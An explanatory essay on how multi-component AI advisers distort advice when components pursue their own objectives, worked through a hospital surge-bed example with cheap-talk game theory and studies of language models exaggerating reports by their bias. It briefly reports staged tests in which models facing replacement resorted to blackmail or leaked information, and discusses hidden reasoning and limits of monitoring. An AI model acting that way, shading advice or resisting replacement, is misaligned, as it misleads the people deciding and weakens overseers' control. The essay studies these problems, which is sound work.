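# How AI advisers built from several components distort their advice when each component pursues its own objective

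## Composite AI advisers and where their components' objectives come from

A composite adviser is an AI system in which several models or modules, called components, work on a question and deliver one recommendation to a person. One component may search for evidence, another may make a forecast, and another may write the report. The principal is the person who receives the advice, makes the decision and bears its result. The term comes from economics, where the principal is whoever delegates a task and the agent is whoever takes it on, as Korinek and Balwit explain in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022).

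Every component has a local objective, which is whatever its makers trained, prompted or paid it to maximise. The principal has a global objective, her own measure of how good the decision is. The two can differ, for example, because a developer scored the component on something easy to measure or because a supplier earns more from one answer than from another.

Suppose a hospital manager must decide how many surge beds (extra beds held in reserve for a wave of admissions) to open next week. She consults a system in which one component forecasts demand, another works out costs and a third writes up the advice. Similar systems already exist in medicine. Oxford University's Department of Oncology worked with Microsoft to build and deploy three agents that summarise patient charts, determine the stage of a cancer and draft treatment plans, according to Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action*. A tumour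 board, the group of specialists who review a patient's treatment, then looks over the drafts.

### Three structures

Researchers commonly sort systems of language-model agents into those that are hierarchical, centralised, decentralised, or organised around a shared pool of messages (*InconLens*, 2026). For advice, it is more useful to sort systems by the route findings take to the principal, which gives a chain, an orchestrator with workers, and a panel.

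In a chain, each component receives the previous one's output and passes on its own version, which makes it an intermediary. One example is Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee (gauravanand, 2026), describes a feature called Critique, in which one model plans the task, retrieves material and writes a draft, and a second model reviews the draft and produces an improved report. According to Microsoft's support page, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude makes the second pass, for customers in an early-access programme. The blog post says the reviewer is not a second author, but users receive the reviewer's version, so they don't see what it cut or softened unless they ask for the draft.

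An orchestrator is a component that divides the task among the others and assembles their results. *InconLens* lists centralised systems with an orchestrator among the most widely used, and describes an orchestrator that also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system in detail, Claude's Research feature. A lead agent analyses the user's question and starts subagents, typically three to five at once. Each has its own prompt, tools and context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at one time). The subagents search, filter what they find and return a condensed version. The lead agent writes the answer from these, and another agent then adds the citations, so the last steps form a short chain.

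In the third arrangement, the panel, several components answer the same question separately, and an aggregation rule combines their reports into one recommendation. The rule may be a vote, an average or a summary by another model. Council, which Microsoft introduced alongside Critique, runs an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model on the same question. Each writes a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where the two agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. Users keep both full reports, according to Microsoft's support page, so Council does not quite produce a single recommendation, although a busy manager may well read only the summary.

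Firms have good reason to build these systems. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. Similarly, gauravanand reported that Critique beat the single-model version of Researcher in factual accuracy, depth, presentation and citations on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Both results come from the vendors, and neither measures whether anyone made a better decision afterwards. In the second, another language model graded the outputs against a rubric.

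### What counts as distortion

To call advice distorted, one needs something to compare it with. The reference recommendation is what the same system would advise if every component used the same information to serve the global objective. Write I for the information the components hold in a particular case, r(I) for the reference recommendation and a for the recommendation the system actually delivers. The distortion in that case is

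D(I) = E[a | I] − r(I),

where E[a | I] is the average recommendation over many runs on the same information. Random error is the scatter of single runs around that average. Say the reference recommendation is 55 beds, and repeated runs of the hospital's system give anything from 57 to 67, with a mean of 62. The distortion is 7 beds and the scatter is 5 beds either way. More runs give a better estimate of the 7 and do nothing to shrink it.

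The average has to be taken within a single case. A system that advises ten beds too many in quiet weeks and ten too few in busy ones can have a mean gap of zero across the year even though its advice is bad every week.

Anthropic's account contains both kinds of failing. Its agents took different paths from run to run even with identical prompts, which is random variation. Human testers also noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs, a preference that rerunning the agents would not remove.

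A systematic fault that comes from lack of skill is not a distortion. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. One car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beach road, because its objective differs from hers. Another takes the beach road because it cannot work out which route is best. They treat alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capability (how well an agent pursues whatever preferences it has) as independent quantities. In their model each agent has its own human principal, whereas the components of a composite adviser share one, but the same distinction applies. The reference recommendation keeps the components' skill fixed and changes only their objectives. If a forecaster always undercounts flu cases because its method is poor, the reference recommendation contains the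 same undercount, so the gap D does not include it.

By this standard, the agents' use of content farms looks more like a problem with their objectives. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts and says this helped resolve the problem, which suggests that the agents could tell good sources from bad ones once they were prompted to.

Distorted advice takes several forms, all of which can arise in the hospital example. The forecaster may shade a number, reporting 62 beds when its own estimate is 55. It may be vague, reporting "between 50 and 80" when its data support a range of 52 to 58. The report writer may omit a finding, such as a neighbouring hospital having fifteen free beds. It may also choose which options the manager sees, offering her only 60, 70 or 80 beds. Omissions and selective lists of options can leave every sentence of a report true, so checking its facts will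 not expose them. For advice that is not a single number, an auditor can set the variable a to the number of beds the manager ends up opening.

Messages between components are often cheap talk, the economists' term for communication that the sender can produce without effort or penalty and the receiver cannot verify. A sentence such as "demand will probably be high" is cheap talk, but a citation that the manager can open and read is not.

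### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists have studied advice and delegation between people with different aims since the 1970s, as the principal-agent problem. The principal delegates because the agent has more time, skill or knowledge, and she must leave the agent some discretion to benefit from them. Korinek and Balwit point out that this discretion causes harm when the agent's aims diverge from the principal's. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this theory and the law of agency to AI agents. He warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

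Principal-agent theory distinguishes two kinds of information that the principal can lack. Under hidden information, also called adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant before the bargain that the principal does not, as when the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound and the buyer can't tell. Under hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking on the task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000 and a one-third chance of one worth $500, and idling reverses the odds. If the owner cannot see the worker's effort and pays a fixed wage, the worker idles and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If she instead pays $100 only after a $2,000 find, the worker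 has a reason to work hard and her expected profit rises to about $1,433.

In the hospital, the forecaster's view of the admissions data is hidden information, while whether it ran twenty scenarios or stopped after two is hidden action. The distinction is less clear for software than for employees because nobody signs a contract with a language model. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating deployment as the point at which the contract is made.

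They argue that systems of several language-model agents meet both conditions of the theory, private information and conflicting goals. In most of their discussion, the principal is an orchestrator, an agent that supervises the others. A composite adviser then contains the problem twice, because the manager delegates to the orchestrator and the orchestrator delegates to its workers. They use the standard term "agency loss" for the shortfall between what the principal intended and what the system does.

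They trace private information to three properties of language models. First, context windows are finite, so anything a worker reads and does not pass on stays with that worker. Second, a supervisor cannot read the model's policy, meaning the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs, even with access to every parameter. Third, the model's reasoning is largely hidden. Its explanations often come after the fact and may not match the computation that produced the answer, and newer techniques move part of the reasoning out of words and into internal numerical states.

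Rauba and colleagues argue that requiring the supervisor to check everything would be impractical. A human who checks every step may spend longer than the task itself would have taken. A supervising model has a limited context window, and models tend to lose information in long inputs. Rauba and colleagues add that if checking took no time or effort, there would be little reason to delegate at all. Their argument is convincing against complete transparency but weaker against sampling, since an orchestrator that reads the full record of one worker in twenty does far less checking and may still deter or discover a good deal of distortion.

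The case for conflicting goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues rely mostly on staged tests, especially those of Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which models in simulated settings learned that they faced replacement. Some of them resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In such tests the experimenters create the conflict, which is between a model and a human organisation. Rauba and colleagues themselves describe the case of one model deceiving another as forward-looking. The tests show that models can act on a conflicting goal when the scenario provides one, but not how often a component in a deployed adviser has such a goal.

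A composite adviser's components, however, can have objectives that differ from its user's without any covert plan. For example, a forecaster whose developer penalised it for shortages has a different objective from the manager's because of how it was built.

Rauba and colleagues argue that economic theory's assumption of a calculating maximiser suits language models better than people, because developers train these models to optimise an objective function. But training rewards certain outputs in certain situations, and the finished model may not pursue the same reward in situations that training didn't cover. An objective inferred from a component's training is therefore a hypothesis about its behaviour that still needs to be tested.

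### Where local objectives come from

The most direct source of a component's objective is a separate training reward. The developer scores the component on its own output, usually by whatever is easy to measure, and adjusts it until the score goes up. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a social network whose recommendation model maximises user engagement but also increases political polarisation.

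Role prompts also set objectives, and they are far easier to inspect because they are plain text. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the lead agent gave only short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The reviewing model in Microsoft's Critique is instructed to assess the reliability of sources, the completeness of the report and whether citations support its claims. These criteria are useful, but a model that follows them faithfully could still drop a relevant, poorly sourced warning that the reader would have wanted to see.

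A supplier's commercial interests can also shape a component's objective, through the choice of reward or prompt. Critique and Council both run on models from two outside companies, so the company assembling the adviser did not train all of its parts and may have to ask others what those parts learned to maximise. That alone is not evidence of bias. The concern would be more concrete if the hospital bought its demand forecaster from a firm that also rents out beds.

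Finally, models acquire some goals in training that nobody intended, such as the self-preservation that Rauba and colleagues discuss. No document records these goals, so an auditor can look for them only in behaviour. The staged tests are the main evidence that they matter.

Even a well-intentioned designer can end up with the wrong objective. Korinek and Balwit trace this failure to one of three steps: identifying the principal's goals, conveying them to the agent, or having the agent translate them into action. The duplicated chip research failed at the second step. Korinek and Balwit warn particularly about the first, because people weigh many subgoals against one another, often without noticing, and a system given only one of them may pursue it at the expense of the rest.

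Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a formal version of that warning. In their model, a state of the world s has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the principal's utility U rises strictly with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises strictly with every attribute. When C(s) = 0, raising one attribute therefore requires lowering another. Each attribute sᵢ cannot fall below a floor bᵢ. The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and it improves the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

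Their first result is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster if the floors are tolerable. The second result gives the condition under which it is. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the principal is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute leaves the principal with utility u or less, however low u is. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed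 for every proxy.

The paper illustrates the model with a service that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally, and the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the service optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. Some arithmetic on the paper's example shows how much the loss depends on the lowest value each attribute can take. True utility is highest when all four attributes are at 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy's optimum puts revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. That loss of about 30 per cent is serious but bounded. The loss grows without limit only as the minimum values are lowered.

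This result applies only partly to an adviser. A component that recommends a number of beds does not optimise the hospital indefinitely, because the manager decides whether to follow the advice and only so many beds can be opened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the proxy stays fixed. They show that the principal can gain if she revises it at intervals, or if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, though each remedy carries further conditions. The direction of the effect still applies to an adviser. If the forecaster's objective omits exhausted nurses or postponed operations, its recommendations will tend to sacrifice those things first, but the size of that tendency has to be established separately.

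### The hospital's system and its inventory

The hospital has 100 surge beds. Let θ be the share that next week's patients will need, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely before anyone looks at the data. The manager chooses a, the share to open. Opening too few beds leaves patients waiting, and opening too many takes nurses away from other wards. She regards errors of the same size in either direction as equally bad, with the harm growing as the square of the error, so her loss is (a − θ)². She does best by opening exactly the share that patients need.

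A component's bias, b, is the gap between the action that scores highest on its local objective and the action that is best for the principal. The demand forecaster has a bias of +0.12, so in a week when patients need 55 beds, it scores highest if the manager opens 67. The cost component has a bias of −0.08 and scores highest that week if the manager opens 47.

Ordinary penalties produce biases of this size. Suppose the data leave demand uncertain by 20 beds either way, with every number in that span of 40 equally likely, and the forecaster loses four points for each missing bed and one for each idle bed. Its expected loss is lowest at the level that demand has a one-in-five chance of exceeding, because one more bed there has a one-in-five chance of saving four points and a four-in-five chance of losing one, which balance. That level is four-fifths of the way up the span, 12 beds above the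 middle. The manager's own expected loss is lowest at the middle. If the cost component loses seven points for each idle bed and three for each missing one, its best level is, by the same reasoning, three-tenths of the way up, 8 beds below the middle. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that both components know θ exactly but keep the same biases.

The report writer earns its reward when the manager accepts the advice, so the direction of its bias depends on her. Whatever the patients need, she is more likely to accept a smaller number if she has turned down large requests before, and a larger one if she fears a repeat of last winter's shortage.

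A component has local-global alignment if whatever raises its local objective also raises the expected global objective. The forecaster nearly meets this condition but doesn't. In a week when patients need 55 beds, raising the advice from 40 to 50 improves both the forecaster's score and the manager's result, but raising it from 55 to 67 improves the score and harms her. Because the two objectives agree when the advice is far too low and diverge only near the right answer, the forecaster could easily pass a rough test of whether it helps at all.

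An auditor new to this system would first list the information each component has, what raises its score and who receives its output.

| Component | What it knows | What raises its score | Source of the objective | Bias | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Admissions data and infection trends, and from them θ | Accurate forecasts, with four points off for a missing bed and one for an idle bed | Training reward | +0.12 | Report writer |
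| Cost component | The same admissions data (so also θ), staff rosters, the cost of each bed | Low waste, with seven points off for an idle bed and three for a missing bed | Role prompt from the finance office | −0.08 | Report writer |
| Report writer | The two reports and the manager's past decisions, but no admissions data | The manager's acceptance of the advice | Supplier's choice of reward, since satisfied customers renew | None fixed; towards what she usually accepts | Manager |

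The last column shows that the manager receives only the report writer's output. She sees the forecast and the cost estimate only as the report writer presents them, and the report writer has no data of its own to check them against. No component's score depends directly on the manager's loss.

Some entries will be harder to fill in than these. A supplier may decline to disclose a training reward, and no one will have a record of a goal that a model picked up by accident. An auditor should mark these cells as unknown rather than fill them with the supplier's description of the product. The entries for bias need the same caution, because they are derived from the stated penalties. Anthropic presumably never prompted its early agents to favour content farms, so an inventory of their instructions would not have listed that preference. People found it by watching which sources the agents chose.

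## Estimating the distortion from one biased component

The forecaster in the hospital's system has a bias of +0.12, or 12 beds. The effect of this bias on the manager's decision depends on what the forecaster reports and how the manager interprets it. To isolate this component, suppose the forecaster reports directly to the manager, without a cost component or a report writer.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender observes the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The messages are cheap talk, which means they do not enter the payoffs directly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches ideas from game theory with ideas from machine learning, distinguishes cheap talk from signalling and Bayesian persuasion. In signalling, sending the message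 lowers the sender's payoff, which makes the message credible. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose. Messages between trained components can also be cheap talk. The forecaster's report is an example, because the forecaster's score depends on how many beds the manager opens, whatever words led her to open them.

### Why full honesty breaks down

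As before, θ is the share of beds that patients will need, with all values equally likely, and the manager loses (a − θ)² when she opens a share a. The forecaster knows θ and loses (a − θ − b)², so its loss is smallest when she opens θ + b. This squared loss replaces the four-to-one penalties used in the inventory and leads to the same best level. Both sides know the rules, including b.

Suppose the forecaster reports θ honestly and the manager opens as many beds as it reports. In a week when patients need 55 beds, the forecaster could get its highest possible score by reporting 67, because she would then open 67. If she expects this and subtracts 12 from every report, it scores highest by reporting 79. Whatever she subtracts, the forecaster gains by adding 12 more than that to θ, until its reports reach the top of the scale.

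The forecaster can exaggerate in any language where each message identifies one value of θ. The manager opens exactly the value identified, so a forecaster that knows θ is 0.55 can gain by sending the message for 0.67. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own).

Vague messages can survive where precise ones cannot. Take two numbers of beds that the manager might open in response to different messages, a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the smaller. The forecaster scores better with whichever is nearer to θ + b. The two give equal scores when θ + b lies halfway between them, which happens at

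t = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b.

The forecaster sends the message that leads to a₁ when θ is below t and the one that leads to a₂ when θ is above t. The same holds for every pair of responses, so the values of θ that produce a given response form an unbroken interval. A message lets the manager learn at most which interval θ is in.

There can be only a few such intervals. The manager does best by opening a number of beds equal to the average of the interval she has learned about, so a₁ ≤ t. The formula then gives a₂ − a₁ ≥ 2b. With a bias of 12 beds, any two of her responses must be at least 24 beds apart.

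The exact lengths follow from the boundaries. Call them t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. Since all values are equally likely, the manager opens the midpoint of each interval, a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2. At the boundary t_j the forecaster must score equally well with the message below and the message above, so

t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1})/2 = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1})/4.

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

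t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Reports of low demand can be fairly precise because a forecaster that gains from extra beds has little reason to send them falsely. It does have a reason to report high demand even when demand is lower, so those reports can convey less information.

If the lowest interval has length ℓ₁, the N lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hence

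ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N.

This length has to be positive, so N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The largest number of intervals that satisfies the condition is

N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is left and the messages carry no information at all.

### The forecaster's case

With b = 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.17. N(N − 1) is 2 for two intervals, which is below this limit, and 6 for three, which is above it, so there can be at most two intervals. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper has length 0.74. The manager therefore learns only whether patients will need more or fewer than 26 beds. She opens 13 beds if they need fewer and 63 if they need more. In a week when patients need exactly 26 beds, the forecaster scores highest if she opens 38. Both 13 and 63 are 25 beds away from 38,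 so switching messages would not raise its score.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared error is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The manager's expected loss is therefore

(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.0352.

Without any information she would open 50 beds every week and lose 1/12, or 0.0833. Taking the square root of each loss and converting to beds gives a typical error of about 19 beds with the forecaster's vague reports and about 29 without them. The biased forecaster is still worth consulting because it removes a little more than half of the loss.

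The distortion varies in size and direction from week to week. When patients need 55 beds, the reference recommendation is 55 but the manager opens 63, eight too many. When they need 90, she again opens 63, which is 27 too few, even though the forecaster is biased towards more beds. The errors cancel over the year because she always opens the average of an interval, so a yearly average would not show them.

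Two intervals is also the most the theory allows here. There is always a babbling equilibrium too, in which the messages contain no information and the manager ignores them. When the theory allows more than two intervals, there is also an equilibrium for each smaller number. If the cost component alone advised the manager, the pattern would be reversed. Its bias of −0.08 allows three intervals, about 65, 33 and 1 beds long from the bottom up, and gives her a loss of 0.0263.

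The forecaster also does worse when its reports are vague. Its expected loss in the two-interval equilibrium is 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496, whereas under complete honesty it would lose only b², or 0.0144. It would therefore score better if it could commit to honest reports before seeing the data. But once it has seen the data, it would score better still by exaggerating, and a manager who knows this will not believe even an honest report.

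### Language models as senders

Crawford and Sobel's sender works out its best message and expects the receiver to work out its best response. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same by putting them in the sender's place. In each prompt, the model received θ to six decimal places, the size of the bias and the sender's objective, and had to reply with one short message without explanation. One version of the prompt was neutral, another instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and another stressed accurate and honest communication. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 values of θ.

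This plan, registered in advance, covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B and took 12,000 calls. The study then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including two further prompts and a rerun of Claude Sonnet 5 at a higher effort setting, the study used 39,569 calls in total.

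The receiver was a statistical decoder, not a person who read the messages and chose an action. The decoder was fitted on messages paired with their true values of θ, then used to estimate θ from other messages. The information score is the share of the uncertainty about θ that the message removes, with θ sorted into 20 equal bins. A score of 0 is babbling and 1 is full disclosure.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
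|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The last column averages the three prompts and excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of calls, above the preset limit of 10%. The models revealed less information as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. But at every positive bias they revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, by a factor of 1.8 at the smallest bias and 4.5 at the largest.

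The reported numbers were roughly the truth plus the bias. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues regressed the number in each message on the true value, θ, the slope was practically one and the intercept was practically the bias, b. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of θ + b. A forecaster that behaved this way with a bias of 12 would report 67 whenever patients needed 55.

Telling the models to be honest made almost no difference. A third of the reports at a bias of 0.01 came from the honesty prompt, so the prompt can hardly have stopped the models from adding the bias. This is discouraging for developers who hope to remove a component's bias by telling it to be accurate, though the same prompt also stated the payoff that the models were adjusting for.

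A constant exaggeration gains the sender nothing if the receiver corrects for it. The decoder learned to do this, which left the sender with a loss of about b², where b is its bias. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's median loss was 0.0163. Subtracting b² implies a receiver loss of roughly 0.002, compared with 0.0352 in equilibrium.

One of the added prompts tested whether the models could have played the equilibrium. It described the equilibrium as dividing the scale into intervals and gave their number but not their locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning hardly ever did.

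The formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in the models' training data, so a model could answer correctly without working out the strategy. As a control, the last prompt gave a number of intervals two higher than the true one, which no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes checked the number. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly accepted the false number and sent bare labels such as "Interval 9", so when it succeeded with the correct hint, it may have calculated the strategy or may have applied a familiar formula to whatever number it was given.

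The hint made the sender worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Against a decoder that learns whatever code the sender uses, the sender's loss is b² under full disclosure and larger under the vague equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, the losses are 0.0144 and 0.0496 respectively. The models' openness therefore cannot count as restraint, because it also reduced the sender's loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would next run a test in which vagueness benefits the sender.

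Their account of their own errors is useful to anyone planning a similar audit. The original decoder took the first number in each message and put them all on one scale. That worked while the messages were plain numbers. After the hint, the models wrote "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the decoder placed 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimals in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder classed it as a sender with two intervals and an information score of 0.170. A corrected decoder, which handles each kind of message separately, found six intervals and a score of 0.540.

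The procedure that counted intervals had a separate fault. It penalized extra intervals so heavily that it could never report more than two. A third decoder, kept for comparison, used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings do not preserve the value of a written number, so this decoder classified nearly full disclosure as babbling. The authors caught the first error only by rereading the raw messages. They then added a check that extracts each stated interval from the text and compares it with the theoretical one, without a fitted procedure. An auditor who scores a component's reports with another model runs the same risk and should read a sample of the reports herself.

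The study is a preprint, although its code and every message are public. A more serious limitation is that the models had no stake in the payoff, which was only described in the prompt. The prompt also gave them b as a number, so they could add the bias in one step of arithmetic. The hospital's forecaster would have acquired its bias from thousands of penalties in training, without the figure 0.12 being written anywhere, and its reports may not be off by exactly that amount.

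### Senders trained on their own reward

Two groups of economists have used reinforcement learning to train senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that brought higher rewards. These senders are simple tables of estimated payoffs rather than language models, but their bias is part of the reward.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained both the sender and the receiver. The sender saw one of six evenly spaced states and chose among six messages, and the receiver chose among eleven actions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. In most runs the pair settled into an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, which include the forecaster's 0.12, the pair reached either the most informative equilibrium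 or the second most informative. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the most informative one. The pattern held with three or nine states and with other loss functions.

These senders became vague, as expected from the theory. A component trained against a receiver that adapts to it may therefore behave quite differently from a language model that has only been given a description of its payoff.

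Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, show that bias can also keep the sender's language changing indefinitely instead of settling into vagueness. They trained only the sender. Their receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and gives the best response to it, without trying to teach the sender anything. They prove that once the bias passes a small threshold, 0.025 on the grid of 21 states in their simulations, learning never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, and learning of this kind can settle only close to an equilibrium.

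In their simulations, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender uses shared messages for the highest states. Below a cut-off, almost every state has its own message, but the sender keeps learning to replace it with the message of a higher state, which leads to a higher action. The lowest message gradually falls out of use, and the receiver then treats it as uninformative and responds with an action near the average. That action suits the sender in states near the middle, so the sender starts using the abandoned message there, and the cycle continues. At any one moment the messages are highly informative, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium.

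The two studies differ in who learns, the number of states and whether experimentation eventually stops, so comparing them does not reveal which difference produces the cycling. Calvano and colleagues also give their receiver the unusual advantage of knowing the sender's strategy at every moment, whereas a hospital manager would not always know the forecaster's strategy. They conjecture that a receiver who lags behind the sender's changes in strategy would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

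Exaggeration also appeared when there was no bias. With b = 0, none of the main runs reached complete honesty, although even the worst delivered 98% of the possible benefit. The sender occasionally sends a random message in order to learn, so the receiver acts closer to the average than each message suggests. The sender then learns to exaggerate to offset this. Reducing the experimentation very slowly nearly always removed this exaggeration, but when the bias was positive, the slower reduction lowered the sender's payoff. Exaggerated reports from a component that is still learning therefore do not prove to an auditor that its objective differs from the principal's.

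### Subtracting the bias

If the forecaster shifts its report to θ + b and the manager knows b, she can subtract it and recover θ. If the forecaster is vague and reports only that demand will exceed 26 beds, she can't recover θ by subtraction, because the report leaves out the detail she needs.

Suppose the reports are shifted and she doesn't know by how much. If she takes them at face value, her loss is b², or 0.0144, from an error of 12 beds every week. If she subtracts a guess c, her loss is (b − c)², so any guess between 0 and 24 beds is better than no correction. Subtracting 30 beds would give a loss of 0.0324, more than twice the loss with no correction.

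*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) reviews experiments in which people made both mistakes. In some, receivers relied too heavily on biased messages even though they knew the sender's incentives. In others, receivers discounted messages too much out of caution or general distrust. Telling the manager that the forecaster leans towards more beds may therefore not be enough, because she also needs a numerical estimate of the bias.

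The manager can estimate b from past weeks as the average gap between the forecaster's reports and the number of beds patients needed. If demand is uncertain by 20 beds either way, as in the inventory's example, one week's gap has a standard deviation of about 11.5 beds. The average over 50 independent weeks has a standard error of about 1.6 beds, and an error of that size in the correction adds only about 0.0003 to the manager's loss. The correction doesn't remove the uncertainty in demand, which would exist even with an unbiased forecaster.

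If no report can exceed 100 beds, every week in which patients need between 88 and 100 beds produces a report of 100. The manager's best choice is then 94, the middle of that range, because subtracting 12 would give 88, the lowest need consistent with the report. If the manager chooses 94, the capped reports add only about 0.0001 to the manager's average loss.

A single correction also assumes that the bias is the same in every case, which may not be true. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, can favour particular writing styles regardless of quality. These preferences are entangled with the content, vary with the prompt and are nonlinear, so the paper concludes that a simple global correction cannot work. It studies style rather than inflated forecasts, but a component trained on such scores could well have a bias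 that changes from case to case. The manager can check by plotting the weekly gaps against the size of the forecast. If the forecaster adds nothing in quiet weeks and 24 beds in busy ones, subtracting the average of 12 leaves an error of 12 beds in both.

The correction also works only while the forecaster keeps reporting in the same way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk as their model on the grounds that an AI adviser cannot commit itself to a verified way of reporting. A component that has stopped learning comes closer to commitment than this suggests, because it turns data into reports in a fixed way that an auditor can test. If the supplier keeps training the forecaster on the manager's decisions, it will learn from decisions that include her subtraction, and it may start to report 79 where it used to report 67. The inventory of components should therefore include whether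 each one still learns from the principal's responses, and the manager should estimate b again after every update.

### Handing over the decision

The manager could also let the forecaster set the number of beds. It would choose θ + b, so in a week when patients need 55 beds it would open 67. Her loss would again be b² = 0.0144, less than half the 0.0352 she loses in the two-interval equilibrium. She would have 12 surplus beds every week, but the decision would use all of the forecaster's information.

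Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds more widely. A principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask it for advice, provided that the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the hospital's version, a little algebra shows why. With N intervals, the manager's loss from communication comes to

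1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², which is the whole loss from delegation, so delegation always gives the smaller loss. At a bias of 0.01, for instance, the loss is 0.0033 with communication and 0.0001 with delegation. When only babbling is possible, delegation is still better until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. Beyond that point, she does better to ignore the forecaster and open 50 beds every week.

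The figure of 0.0144 does not account for the ends of the scale. The forecaster cannot open more than 100 beds, which limits the surplus in the busiest weeks and lowers the manager's expected loss to 0.0132. If the manager sets a fixed ceiling and lets the forecaster choose any number up to 88, her expected loss falls a little further, to 0.0121.

A veto is a different safeguard, and Dessein found that keeping one usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A person who must approve each of an AI system's decisions holds something like a veto. One plausible reason for the result is that an agent expecting a veto proposes what will pass, so its proposals reveal less. The result assumes that the agent anticipates the principal's response, which a language model may or may not do. It also leaves out other reasons for human approval, such as catching plain mistakes.

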